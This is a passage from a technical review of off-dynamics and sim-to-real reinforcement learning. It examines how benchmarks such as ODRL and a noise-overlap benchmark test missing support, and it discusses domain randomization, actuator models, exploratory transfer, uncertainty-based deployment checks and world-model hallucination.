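A shared benchmark would make scores comparable, but it could rank methods on how they handle missing support only if some of its tasks included target transitions that the source simulator never produces. Le Pham Van and colleagues built their environments to test this. ODRL, the benchmark behind many of the newer scores, covers far more kinds of change, but its designers did not choose them for their effect on support.

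### Noise that only partly overlaps

Le Pham Van and colleagues used the ant, half cheetah, hopper and walker, which are four standard simulated robots. After each step, the simulator adds random noise to the robot's positions and velocities. The noise distribution differs between the source and the target, and the target's lies partly outside the source's range.

For the hopper, the source adds uniform noise between −0.01 and 0.01 to each position coordinate (in metres for distances and radians for angles). The target's noise range has the same width but starts at −0.005, 0 or 0.005. The source therefore covers 75%, 50% or 25% of the target's range, and the paper calls these settings large, medium and small overlap.

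Those percentages apply to a single coordinate. In the standard model, the hopper has six position coordinates: horizontal position, height, tilt and three joint angles. The simulator draws noise for each separately, and the source can reproduce a target step only if all six values fall within the source's range. At 75% per coordinate, the chance of that is 0.75^6, or about 18%. So even at "large" overlap, the source cannot produce about four out of five target steps.

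The walker has nine position and nine velocity coordinates. The noise is uniform between −0.02 and 0.02 in the source and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.004 in the target.

| | Large overlap | Medium overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, covered per position coordinate | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Hopper, covered in all six | 18% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| Hopper, average shift per step | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
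| Walker, covered per coordinate | 89% | 50% | 11% |
| Walker, covered in all eighteen | 13% | 0.0004% | Practically 0 |
| Walker, average position shift per step | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 |

All the methods used the same five random seeds, and most trained for a million steps. DADS and DARC took one target step for every ten source steps, and fine-tuning got 100,000 target steps after its source training. The paper reports the results as learning curves rather than tables. When the overlap was large, the methods performed similarly. As it shrank, returns dropped sharply for DARC and importance weighting, while DADS stayed ahead on most tasks. GARAT, which learns to alter the agent's actions so that the simulator behaves more like the target, did poorly throughout, although its policy trained for only 100,000 steps.

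DADS beat fine-tuning on every robot except the half cheetah. In six of the twelve comparisons, it also beat an agent trained entirely in the target, so that agent's score is a useful reference but not an upper limit.

### Overlap and drift change together

The main weakness of this design is that reducing the overlap also pushes the robot harder in one direction, as the last row for each robot in the table shows. Le Pham Van and colleagues reduced the overlap by moving the target noise further from zero. On the hopper, this triples the average push from the large-overlap setting to the small-overlap one. If a method does worse at small overlap, the experiment cannot show whether this is because the source lacks the necessary outcomes or because a policy trained without a steady push cannot withstand a stronger one.

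The push is substantial. The paper's sample code for the walker adds the noise to all nine positions, including the tilt of the body. At small overlap, the noise increases the tilt by an average of 0.025 radians per step, and an episode ends when the tilt reaches 1 radian. If nothing counteracted the push, the walker would fail after 40 steps, compared with 67 at large overlap.

The same code calculates the reward from the robot's horizontal movement after adding the noise. In the standard walker model, a step lasts 8 milliseconds, so an average shift of 0.025 metres adds about 3.1 to the reward at every step, three times the bonus for staying upright. At large overlap, the shift adds 1.9. The target therefore gives a higher reward than the source for the same action, although the two domains are supposed to share their rewards, and the difference grows as the overlap shrinks. This raises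 returns, so it can't explain why DARC's return fell, but it does distort comparisons between overlap levels.

The robot also cannot avoid the missing transitions, because the noise is the same whatever it does, so every policy faces the same probability of a missing transition at each step. In the corridor, an agent can take the long route and never slip. An exact version of DARC's correction would penalize every action here equally on average, so it could not steer the agent toward safer behavior. The design therefore tests whether an agent can cope with missing transitions, but not whether it can recognize and avoid them.

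The noise doesn't create many missing states either. The source hopper cannot receive a push of 0.025 in one step, but it can usually reach the same pose in several steps or with a different action. Similarly, in the corridor with the loose plank, the agent falls into the ditch from somewhere else and learns to climb out.

For the hopper and the ant, the velocity part of the noise does not violate full support, because it is Gaussian in both domains and a Gaussian gives every value some probability. The source and target averages are 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations apart, so the overlap is poor but not zero. Importance weighting has high variance when overlap is poor, even if no outcome is missing, which could account for part of its decline on these two robots.

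Noise in the classifiers' inputs is another possible explanation. Le Pham Van and colleagues followed DARC in adding noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the average shift between the domains is at most 0.025 per coordinate. Unless they rescaled the inputs, the noise would hide almost all of that shift, as it did for the sliding block, and DARC would behave much like ordinary source training. However, skewing relies on the same kind of classifier, and removing skewing lowered DADS's returns, so the classifiers probably detected some difference between the domains.

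### ODRL's tasks and budgets

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, argued that researchers kept testing their methods in environments they had built themselves, which made claims of superior performance hard to trust. Their benchmark has 122 tasks in three groups:

- **Locomotion:** 80 tasks with the ant, half cheetah, hopper and walker. The target changes friction or gravity to 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times its normal value, restricts a joint, or alters the size of a body part.
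- **Mazes:** 18 tasks in which the ant must reach a goal. The start and goal stay where they are, but the walls move.
- **Hand manipulation:** 24 tasks in which a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom uses a pen, a door, a hammer or a ball. The target restricts the joints of the thumb and index finger or shortens the other fingers and the index finger.

The standard robot or maze is always the source, and the altered one is the target. Either domain can be a live simulator or a fixed dataset. When both are live, the agent takes a million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target. Fixed target datasets contain 5,000 transitions, or 10,000 for the mazes. Lyu and colleagues kept them small because ordinary offline algorithms can learn good policies from large target datasets, which would make the source unnecessary.

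The main comparison with two live simulators covered 24 of the 122 tasks. No method was best on all of them.

### Which changes add states to the target

The physics in these tasks is deterministic, so almost any change to it makes full support fail, as with the sliding block. Nearly every ODRL task therefore tests support deficiency by the formal definition, even when the change barely affects the robot.

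It is more informative to sort tasks by whether the target contains states that the source never reaches. Lyu and colleagues do not do this. The following classification is inferred from the mechanics of each change, not from measurements of the states agents visit.

| Change in the target | States compared with the source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Mostly the same | Feet slide more or less, but the source robot can reach most of the same poses and speeds |
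| Weaker gravity | Adds some | The robot can jump higher |
| Stronger gravity | Removes some, may add a few | Jumps are lower, but falls are faster |
| Restricted joints | Removes some | The remaining angles are all possible in the source |
| Altered body size | Both | Height and balance change for every pose |
| Moved maze walls | Both | New walls close off some positions and missing walls open others |
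| Restricted finger joints | Removes hand poses, may add object positions | An object may slip into places where a healthy hand would not let it go |
| Shortened fingers | Both | Grips change along with the hand's reach |

Weaker gravity can let a robot reach many states that it can't reach in normal gravity. A robot that leaves the ground at 1 metre per second rises about 5 centimetres in normal gravity and 51 centimetres at a tenth of it. Some of these extra states may not matter, though, because the standard walker's episode ends if its body rises above 2 metres.

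Restricting joints creates very little missing support. At the hardest setting, the ant's ankles can bend only between 30 and 38 degrees instead of between 30 and 70. Pushing against the new limit produces a transition that the source lacks, but the source ant can also adopt the resulting pose. An agent trained in the source may choose the wrong actions, but it will rarely encounter a pose it has never seen.

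The mazes are the most similar to the corridor's ditch. If the source maze has a wall that the target lacks, the ant can stand in places in the target that it can never occupy in the source. One of the small mazes has no inner walls, so using it as the target for a source maze with inner walls only adds positions.

### What the ODRL results say about support

The results seem at first to fit this classification. With two live simulators, no algorithm achieved a meaningful return in the mazes, which add states. Almost every method, however, did quite well with the most severely restricted ankles, which only remove states. Lyu and colleagues concluded from the ankle task that a larger dynamics gap does not necessarily make learning harder.

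But both results have other explanations. In the mazes, the agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Soft actor-critic, which most of the tested methods rely on, failed to reach the goal even after five million steps of training directly in the target. To record any successes for the datasets, the researchers had to use a separate goal-reaching policy guided by waypoints. Because soft actor-critic fails even with full access to the target, we can't tell from the maze results whether the source's missing positions are to blame.

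The scoring may partly explain the ankle result. A score of 100 represents an expert with the same stiff ankles, so the agent doesn't have to match an ant with normal ankles. Restricting the ankles may also make the robot easier to control, since the legs have fewer ways to move badly.

Later work made some progress in the mazes with recorded data. Xia and colleagues tested seven methods on six medium-sized layouts with each of two source datasets, and LoDADA had the highest total both times. The target recordings in ODRL include successful runs, so an agent can learn from them how to get through openings that don't exist in the source. This is much easier than discovering the openings without recorded successes. Even so, when Lyu and colleagues combined such recordings with a live source simulator, most methods scored 0.

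The hand tasks are ambiguous for similar reasons. DARC and importance weighting did better there than the other methods, which would make sense if restricting the fingers mainly removes states, because DARC's correction is designed for outcomes that the target lacks. But soft actor-critic could not learn these tasks either after five million target steps, and PAR often overestimated its values badly. DARC also did comparatively well on the tasks with shortened fingers, which probably add states as well.

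ODRL also found that soft actor-critic often did well when trained on source and target data together, with no correction. The corridor shows why this can work even when the source lacks a state. ODRL draws half of each training batch from the target, although it has only a tenth as much target data as source data. As with H2O, the simulated steps would dilute the slips only enough to make the short route look slightly too good. More importantly, the target half of the batch would include the ditch, so the agent could learn to climb.

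This also makes some of the comparisons unequal. DARC uses target data to train its classifiers but not its policy, while the mixed-data agent trains its policy on target transitions directly. The mixed-data agent may therefore win because of that training, even if the correction is useful.

Lyu and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between a policy's performance in the source and in the target. On the ant at half friction, VGDF did well in the target and badly in the source, while DARC and importance weighting learned policies that did fairly well in the source but usually poorly in the target. Similarly, in the corridor, two agents can both score 100 in the source but 95.3 and 16.8 in the target.

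However, changing friction mostly leaves the reachable states unchanged, so missing states are an unlikely cause here. A simpler explanation is that DARC and importance weighting were the only methods in this comparison whose policies did not train on target transitions. Either way, engineers cannot use source returns to choose between policies, though the evidence for this comes from only two tasks, the friction task and a walker with a restricted foot joint.

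### Newer scores follow the size of the change

On ODRL's 32 gravity and friction tasks, the total scores cited above range from about 900 for plain IQL to 1,504 for CEDGE in May 2026. Xia and colleagues also tested DmC, which uses nearest-neighbour comparisons to guide a diffusion model, and it scored 1,045.

Breaking the scores down by the size of the change shows more clearly what these tasks measure. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* reports separate results for source data, target data and both together on the half cheetah and the walker. Each figure below averages four tasks, one for gravity and one for friction on each robot.

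| Gravity or friction in the target | IQL, source data | IQL, both datasets | IQL, target data | MOBODY | CEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times normal | 10 | 14 | 49 | 41 | 54 |
| 0.5 times normal | 51 | 56 | 36 | 59 | 42 |
| 2 times normal | 34 | 42 | 44 | 52 | 52 |
| 5 times normal | 7 | 25 | 54 | 54 | 59 |

Source data go from useful to nearly useless as the change becomes severe. At half the normal gravity or friction, IQL trained on both datasets beats CEDGE by 14 points, but at a tenth it trails by 40. Whether simple mixing looks like a strong baseline therefore depends heavily on which gravity and friction levels a paper tests.

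The direction of the change matters much less, and an agent trained only on source data did better under weak gravity than under strong gravity. It averaged 13 at a tenth of normal gravity and 2.5 at five times normal, and 31 at half gravity compared with 20 at double. This is the opposite of what we would expect from missing states, since weak gravity adds high jumps that the source robot cannot make. LoDADA's average over all four robots stayed between 33 and 38 at every gravity level.

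This is weak evidence, because the source-only figures cover just two robots and the scores are relative to a different expert at each level. But it suggests that these tasks mainly measure how far the physics has changed. A method could raise its total substantially without getting better at handling states the source never reaches.

A few tasks hardly distinguish between methods. On the hopper at five times normal gravity or friction, no method in either paper scored above 10, and it is hard to tell whether the source, the target data or the learning algorithm is responsible for the low scores.

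The published tables also disagree on 15 of the 32 tasks. The CEDGE paper and Xia and colleagues report the same two average scores for IQL and DARA but assign them to opposite methods. On the walker at double friction, for instance, IQL scores 65.40 and DARA 72.91 in one table, and the reverse in the other. At least one table must have the labels wrong. This has little effect on the totals, and IQL is slightly ahead of DARA in both papers. But comparing these two methods is the most direct way to see whether reward correction helps on a particular task, and for nearly half the tasks a reader can't tell which method scored higher.

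### Swapping the source and the target

Testing whether missing support causes a failure requires benchmarks that change support and as little else as possible. One option is to run each task in both directions, swapping the source and target.

In the original corridor, the source has no slips, and an agent can lose up to 83.2 when it moves to the target. After swapping the two domains, the agent trains with slips, learns to climb and values the short route at 95.3. It then earns 100 in the new target, which has no slips. Total variation and Wasserstein distance are the same in both directions, so distance alone cannot explain why transfer is harmful in only one.

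ODRL's restricted joints would suit this test well. An ant trained with ankles that bend only from 30 to 38 degrees would meet many unfamiliar poses when moved to a healthy body, while an ant moved the other way meets few. Researchers would also have to train an agent directly in each target for comparison, because the healthy robot can probably get more reward.

Two earlier studies each cover one direction. Eysenbach and colleagues disabled a joint in the target, and Guo and colleagues froze one in the source, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to serve as a matched pair.

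The noise benchmark is less suitable. The hopper's position noise has the same width in both domains, so swapping the domains leaves the overlap unchanged and only reverses the direction of the push. For the walker, swapping would restore full support in theory, because Gaussian source noise covers every value, but parts of the target's range would lie more than eight standard deviations from the source's mean.

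Xia and colleagues also ran a test in which they added noise to regions of the source data. It provides little evidence about missing support, because the noise spreads out the recorded outcomes without removing any. The test could be mistaken for a swap because it left the target unchanged.

### Keeping the distance fixed while support changes

A second approach is to compare sources that are about equally far from the target but cover different amounts of it. In the corridor, if the simulator produced one slip in 10,000 steps, the Wasserstein distance to the target would fall only from 1.5 centimetres to 1.497. But the agent would fall into the ditch about 100 times in a million steps on the short route, often enough to learn the way out. If a method succeeds with this source but fails with the original, the missing state is the cause, since almost nothing else differs.

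He and colleagues came close to this in their three-step problem, where the learned policy got worse as they made a critical state rarer in the source. The same idea would work on a robot, which the simulator could occasionally place in a pose it would otherwise never reach.

A benchmark could also use the hopper's noise to separate overlap from drift by keeping the target's position noise between 0.005 and 0.025, as in the small-overlap setting, and changing only the width of the source noise.

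| Source noise | Covered per coordinate | Covered in all six | Wasserstein distance per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 to 0.005 | 0% | 0% | 0.015 |
| −0.010 to 0.010 | 25% | 0.02% | 0.015 |
| −0.020 to 0.020 | 75% | 18% | 0.015 |
| −0.025 to 0.025 | 100% | 100% | 0.015 |

Every row has the same target, average push and distance, so if DARC's return still rose with coverage, drift could not be the reason. However, wider noise might itself produce a more robust policy or make the source harder to learn from. Researchers could check for this by testing the same agents in a target where the noise is centred on zero.

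### Counting visits to uncovered states

An agent that earns 90 in the corridor has probably avoided the ditch, and one that earns 95.3 has learned to get out of it. On a robot with thousands of possible gaits, similar scores could come from either strategy, so the return alone does not show how the agent dealt with a gap in the simulator.

Return alone does not measure how much time the policy spends in states that the source does not cover. An agent can earn a good return by handling those states or by avoiding them, and the number of visits indicates which.

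Missing support is easy to measure in benchmarks because the target is also a simulator. Researchers can look for missing states by recording every state that a policy visits in the target and measuring its distance to the nearest state in the source data. They can reasonably call a state uncovered if this distance is larger than the typical distance between a new source state and the existing ones. They can also find missing transitions by repeating each target step in the source simulator, from the same state with the same action, and comparing the outcomes.

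The simulator may still be able to reach a state that is far from the source data, so the count would include data gaps too. Running the source for longer, with more varied policies, would remove some of these gaps.

Xia and colleagues checked that representative clusters contained samples from both domains. This check shows whether the datasets overlap, but not which states the trained policy visits. A policy can leave the region covered by both datasets within a few steps.

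### Reporting recoverable and terminal states separately

Many of these robots, such as the walker, cannot recover from a fall because falling ends the episode. The half cheetah, however, can keep moving on its back until time runs out. A benchmark total combines scores from both tasks, although they reward different abilities.

Two agents might be tested in two corridors, one with the usual ditch and one with a ditch that has no exit. The first agent always avoids the short route and earns 90 in both. The second always takes the short route, climbs out of the ditch whenever it can, and earns 95.3 in the first corridor and 16.8 in the second. The averages, 90 and 56, make avoidance look far better and hide that the second agent does better when recovery is possible.

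Changing when episodes end for a single robot would give a cleaner comparison than switching between robots. Researchers could let the walker continue after a fall, with enough time to get up, and end the half cheetah's episode when it flips over. This would also test Le Pham Van and colleagues' explanation for their exception, that fine-tuning did well on the half cheetah because it never "dies". If they are right, fine-tuning should catch up with DADS on the modified walker and fall behind it on the modified half cheetah.

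## Physical robots, randomized simulators and detection at deployment

When the target is a physical robot, researchers cannot see exactly what the source leaves out, as they can when both domains are simulators. If a policy fails on the hardware, the cause may be a wrong parameter value in the simulator, such as a friction coefficient 10% too low, or an effect the simulator does not model. Hardware studies seldom distinguish between these causes, although domain randomization, a common remedy, is designed for wrong parameter values.

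### Training across a range of simulators

In domain randomization, the program draws the simulator's parameters, such as mass and friction, from a range at the start of each training episode. The agent has to find one policy that works across the range. If φ stands for the parameters and p(φ) for their distribution, the source dynamics averaged over episodes are

P_rand(s'|s,a) = ∫ P_φ(s'|s,a) p(φ) dφ

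The support of this mixture includes the outcomes of every simulator in the range. The sliding block's stopping distance is inversely proportional to friction, so varying the friction by 10% either way makes the simulated block stop anywhere between 91 and 111 centimetres. The real stopping point of 98 centimetres now lies inside the source's support. Friction also stays constant within an episode, so an agent with memory can estimate it from the first push and adjust the next.

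Suppose a robot's joint responds to each command one step late. The agent pushes the joint right, then left at the next step. During that second step the real joint is still accelerating right, but in a simulator that applies commands immediately, it accelerates left. Giving the simulated joint more mass reduces the acceleration but cannot reverse it, so no range of masses produces the real outcome.

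Wide ranges also have a drawback, even when the simulator models the effect. Suppose engineers add slips to the corridor simulator but don't know how common they are, so they draw the slip probability uniformly from a wide range. The agent learns to climb, but has to choose a route without knowing that episode's slip probability.

| What varies between episodes | Average return on the short route in training | Route chosen | Return in the target |
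|---|---|---|---|
| Only parameters unrelated to slipping | 100 | Short | 16.8 to 95.3 |
| Starting state, sometimes the ditch | 100 | Short | 95.3 |
| Slip probability, 0 to 10% | 95.4 | Short | 95.3 |
| Slip probability, 0 to 30% | 87.6 | Long | 90 |

With the widest range, the agent prepares for corridors far more slippery than the real one and gives up 5.3. The agent switches to the long route when the upper limit passes about 23%. The second row works because the agent practises in the ditch without ever slipping into it, but the simulator's rule for the ditch must be correct.

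*World Translation* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between randomization and system identification, which estimates the simulator's parameters from measurements. Each method gives up either the best policy or the ability to model anything outside a predefined structure.

### Adding the missing effect to the simulator

Motors cause many of these gaps. According to *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (2025), standard randomization may not be enough for some of them, and learning the motor's behaviour from hardware data works better. The paper trains a network that takes the recent errors in a joint's position and velocity and adds a corrective torque in the simulator, so that the simulated joint moves like the real one.

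*KlaskTron* (2026), which presents a physical platform for competing learning agents, replaces the simulator's idealized motor with a small network trained on about 12.5 minutes of recorded motion. The recordings were sampled 50 times per second and include commanded speeds of up to 0.7 metres per second. The network predicts the next velocity from the last ten steps, or 0.2 seconds, of commands and velocities. This history lets it reproduce the delay, and the faster recordings include commanded accelerations that the motor cannot deliver. With the network in place, simulated velocities closely tracked the real ones.

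*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, distinguishes correcting a simulator's outputs from correcting its inputs, the actions it receives. The difference matters for missing support because a corrected action can only lead to outcomes that the simulator produces for some action. This is enough for the late joint, because a push to the right accelerates the simulated joint to the right. As with MOBODY, it is also enough for the sliding block but not for the ditch. Correcting the output could put the agent in the ditch, but only if the hardware data include a slip.

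Contact with the ground makes such corrections harder to learn. *Contact-UAN* (2026) deals with humanoid robots, whose motors behave differently under load, so recordings of motion without contact don't show how the motors behave when the robot stands or lands. A common way to train the correction is to reset the simulator to a recorded state, replay the recorded commands and reduce the difference between the simulated and recorded motion. This isolates the error in the model only if the simulator starts in a state equivalent to the real robot's. When a real robot stands still, the ground supports its weight, but a simulator with soft contacts may not produce the same force if the feet start exactly at the surface. The network could then learn to compensate for a bad starting state instead of the motors' behaviour.

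Engineers can also change the target. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) proposes a low-level controller that makes the physical motors follow the motion of the simulated ones. In the corridor example, this is like putting up a railing beside the ditch. But a controller can't make a motor exceed its physical limits, so the simulated motion has to be one the hardware can produce.

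### Transferring policies that explore

A simulator that matches recorded motion more closely may still not produce a policy that completes the task. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, measured task success directly, using a robot arm that had to push a 75-millimetre-wide puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. They randomized friction in the simulator and added noise to the observations, but policies trained this way still failed on the real arm.

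Fine-tuning the task policy on real data it had collected itself succeeded in none of six runs. Wagenmaker and colleagues then trained 15 policies in the simulator to earn reward while behaving differently from one another. A soft actor-critic agent trained on data these policies collected on the real arm succeeded in all six runs. If both methods had the same chance of success, the probability of a split this complete would be at most 0.05%. The exploratory policies pushed the puck more effectively, so their data contained more information about the task.

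The experiment compares two ways of collecting data and does not isolate the cause of the gap. The real friction could lie outside the randomized range, or the simulator could be wrong about how the arm responds or contacts the puck. Exploration also helped in a simulated hammering task where the gap was only a parameter error, with the nail's position and stiffness well outside the training range. In that task, the policy also learned when fine-tuned on its own data, but more slowly and with a lower final success rate. The puck result is therefore good evidence that exploration helps, but not that support was missing.

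The accompanying theory requires the total variation distance between the real and simulated next-state distributions to be at most ε_sim for every state and action, so the simulator may lack full support if the outcomes it omits are rare enough. By the simulation lemma, the policy that is optimal in the simulator then earns a real return within 2H²ε_sim of the best possible over H steps.

Getting much closer can take a very large number of real episodes if that same policy, with some random actions, collects the data. Wagenmaker and colleagues constructed an example in which the simulator is wrong only at the end of a long path that its best policy never takes. Random actions almost never follow the whole path, so the agent needs on the order of 2^H real episodes, or about a billion for H = 30. A policy trained to explore the simulator can follow the path easily, because the simulator is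 right about every step but the last.

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. In the simulator, it trains a set of policies that together reach every feature of the dynamics at each step.
2. In the real system, it follows one of these policies up to some step and then acts at random until the episode ends.
3. It estimates Q-values from the data by regression and derives a policy from them.
4. It tests this policy and the simulator's best policy in the real system, and keeps the better one.

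The random actions in the second step are necessary because policies that cover the simulator's features may not cover the real system's. The guarantee applies when

ε_sim ≤ λ_min/(64 d H A³)

Here d is the number of features that describe the dynamics, A is the number of actions, and λ_min measures how well exploration in the simulator can reach the least accessible feature. The regression must also be able to represent the relevant values. Coming within ε of the best return then takes on the order of d²H¹⁶/ε⁸ real episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem rules out exponential growth, but doubling H multiplies the number of episodes by 65,536, so the formula doesn't give a practical estimate of how many trials a robot needs.

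The condition on the simulator is strict too. Since λ_min is at most 1/d, a problem with two features, two actions and 100 steps needs an ε_sim below about 1 in 200,000. The original corridor fails whether or not the simulator's unused rule for the ditch is right. If the rule is right, taking "walk" in the ditch leads to an outcome that no policy can produce in the simulator, so λ_min is zero. If the rule wrongly returns the agent to the route, the total variation for that action is 1. The guarantee therefore allows for rare missing transitions but not for a missing state like the ditch.

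The method could still work in the corridor because its exploratory policies would try both routes in the target, and its random actions in the ditch would soon include "climb".

### Measuring disagreement before deployment

When a fall could wreck a robot, engineers want to know beforehand whether the simulator has prepared it. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that requires only a few recordings from the target. Its algorithm, UARL (uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning), trains an ensemble of critics, networks that each estimate Q-values. The critics start from different random weights. After training, they should agree on situations like those they trained on but may disagree on others.

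UARL encourages the differences by using two sets of simulated data. The "nominal" data come from the current range of parameters, and each critic learns to satisfy the Bellman equation on them. The "repulsive" data come from a slightly wider range. On these, the loss includes a penalty proportional to

Σ_i exp( −[Q_i(s,a) − r − γQ_i(s',a')]² / 2δ² )

where δ is a constant. The penalty is largest when critic i satisfies the Bellman equation, so training pushes each critic away from doing so. The procedure then repeats these steps:

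1. UARL calculates the variance of the critics' estimates on the target recordings.
2. If the variance exceeds a threshold, it blocks deployment and moves the repulsive data into the nominal set.
3. It widens the range again, collects new repulsive data and fine-tunes the policy and critics.

Once the variance falls below the threshold, the policy is ready for the target. The threshold comes from the variances in 100 simulated runs under familiar conditions, and is set so that about 95% of such runs would pass. (The text mentions the fifth percentile at one point, but that would block nearly every familiar run.)

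Danesh and colleagues varied the mass, friction and initial noise of standard simulated robots. With the ant's mass multiplied by up to ten, UARL separated familiar from unfamiliar conditions at all three stages of training, while four earlier methods did so inconsistently or not at all. As the range widened, the variance on the target recordings fell and the return in the target rose. When they raised the friction from 0.5 to 0.8 in the middle of a half cheetah episode, the critics' variance jumped with UARL but not with H2O, VGDF or RLPD, another method that learns from both domains.

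UARL was also tested on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. The experiment used ten recorded runs of a safe default policy on the real robot. When the simulated load varied by up to 1 kilogram either way, the variance was too high and UARL blocked the new policy. The policy passed after another 1,000 training steps with the range widened to 3 kilograms. The friction range was widened in the same way. The robot then completed every 60-second walking trial on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo without a failure or an overheated motor, with a 3-kilogram load attached to test the wider mass range.

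This shows that an approved policy can work on hardware, but not that the test prevented an accident. Danesh and colleagues do not give the number of trials, and they report no hardware results for the blocked policy, which might have walked just as well. The experiment concerns parameter errors, because the simulator already had settings for load and friction. A learned model of the motors was in place from the start, so UARL did not have to detect the gap between simulated and real motors.

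### When all the critics make the same mistake

For any state and action, the critics' average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = variance between critics + (average estimate − true value)²

UARL measures only the variance among its critics. Suppose five critics all give the ditch a value of 100, as they might if networks revert to a constant far from their training data. Their variance is zero, but the true value for an agent that walks in the ditch is 0, so the squared error is 10,000 and the test detects none of it.

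Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that low variance does not prove that the target is familiar, since critics can agree by coincidence or share a bias. The penalty on repulsive data offers limited protection because it pushes each critic away from its own Bellman equation, not from the other critics, so two critics with the same error can satisfy the penalty and still agree perfectly. On ANYmal-D there were only two critics. The repulsive data also come from the simulator, so if no parameter setting produces a ditch, nothing in training pushes the critics to disagree about ditches.

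One of the paper's propositions is false in general. It states that any change in the simulator's parameters must change the Q-values by at least a proportional amount, but changing the mass of an object that the robot never touches, for example, need not change any Q-value. The error in the proof is that it uses an upper bound on the change as a lower bound.

The test is also better suited to missing states than to missing transitions, because a critic's estimate depends on the state and action but not on the next state. When an agent slips off the short route, the step begins with a familiar state and action, so the variance between the critics' estimates stays low. It can rise only at the next step, when the agent is in the ditch. If the source has the loose plank, the agent has also trained in the ditch, so the variance stays low at both steps even though the simulator never produces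 a slip from the short route. And if the safe default policy keeps to the long route, the recordings contain nothing unfamiliar.

### World models that have seen only successes

Some researchers replace the hand-written simulator with a world model, a network that learns from recordings to predict the result of an action. Its training data determine which outcomes it can predict reliably. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained one on video from 200 simulated tasks and found that errors were concentrated in states the data rarely covered. In one kind of error, the model redraws an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data. The agent and the goal are in the right places, but every later prediction is based on the wrong walls.

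Hansen and Wang detect such errors partly by repeating each prediction several times with different random noise and measuring how much the results differ. Like UARL's variance, this could miss an error that is the same every time, such as a maze that the model always redraws the same way. They therefore also convert each prediction to an image and back and measure how much it changes. Across about 9,000 test sequences, both measures rose with the actual prediction error.

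Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured a similar problem on a physical robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. They adapted an existing world model to the scene using only successful demonstrations. They altered the actions partway through successful attempts, for instance by opening the gripper too early, and ran the altered sequences on the arm to see which failed. For 65 of 71 failures, the world model's predicted outcome was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure.

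To correct this, they continued training on 90 failed attempts, 24 altered attempts that still succeeded and 31 ordinary successes. A comparison model received the same amount of further training on the 31 ordinary successes alone. Across two tests with 30 failing sequences from demonstrations held out of training, the comparison model made success-like predictions for 27 and the corrected model for 10. When only the 24 altered successes were added, the model still made success-like predictions for all 15 sequences in the first test, so the failed attempts probably account for the improvement.

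Three people also judged the first test's predictions without knowing which model had produced them. By majority vote, they saw success in 8 of 15 predictions from the model before this further training and in none from the corrected model. The automatic measure had counted 13 and 6, so it overstated the problem but also showed a drop after the correction.

This study comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of missing outcomes, because it adds failures to the training data and measures what changes. However, the gap it closes is in the data, since the arm could already produce these failures and the researchers only had to record them. On the arm, they also measured predictions rather than how well a policy performs the task. In simulation, they applied the same kind of training to a model that also chooses the robot's actions. After 5,000 steps of training on grasping failures,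 the model's predictions distinguished success from failure better, but it opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28.
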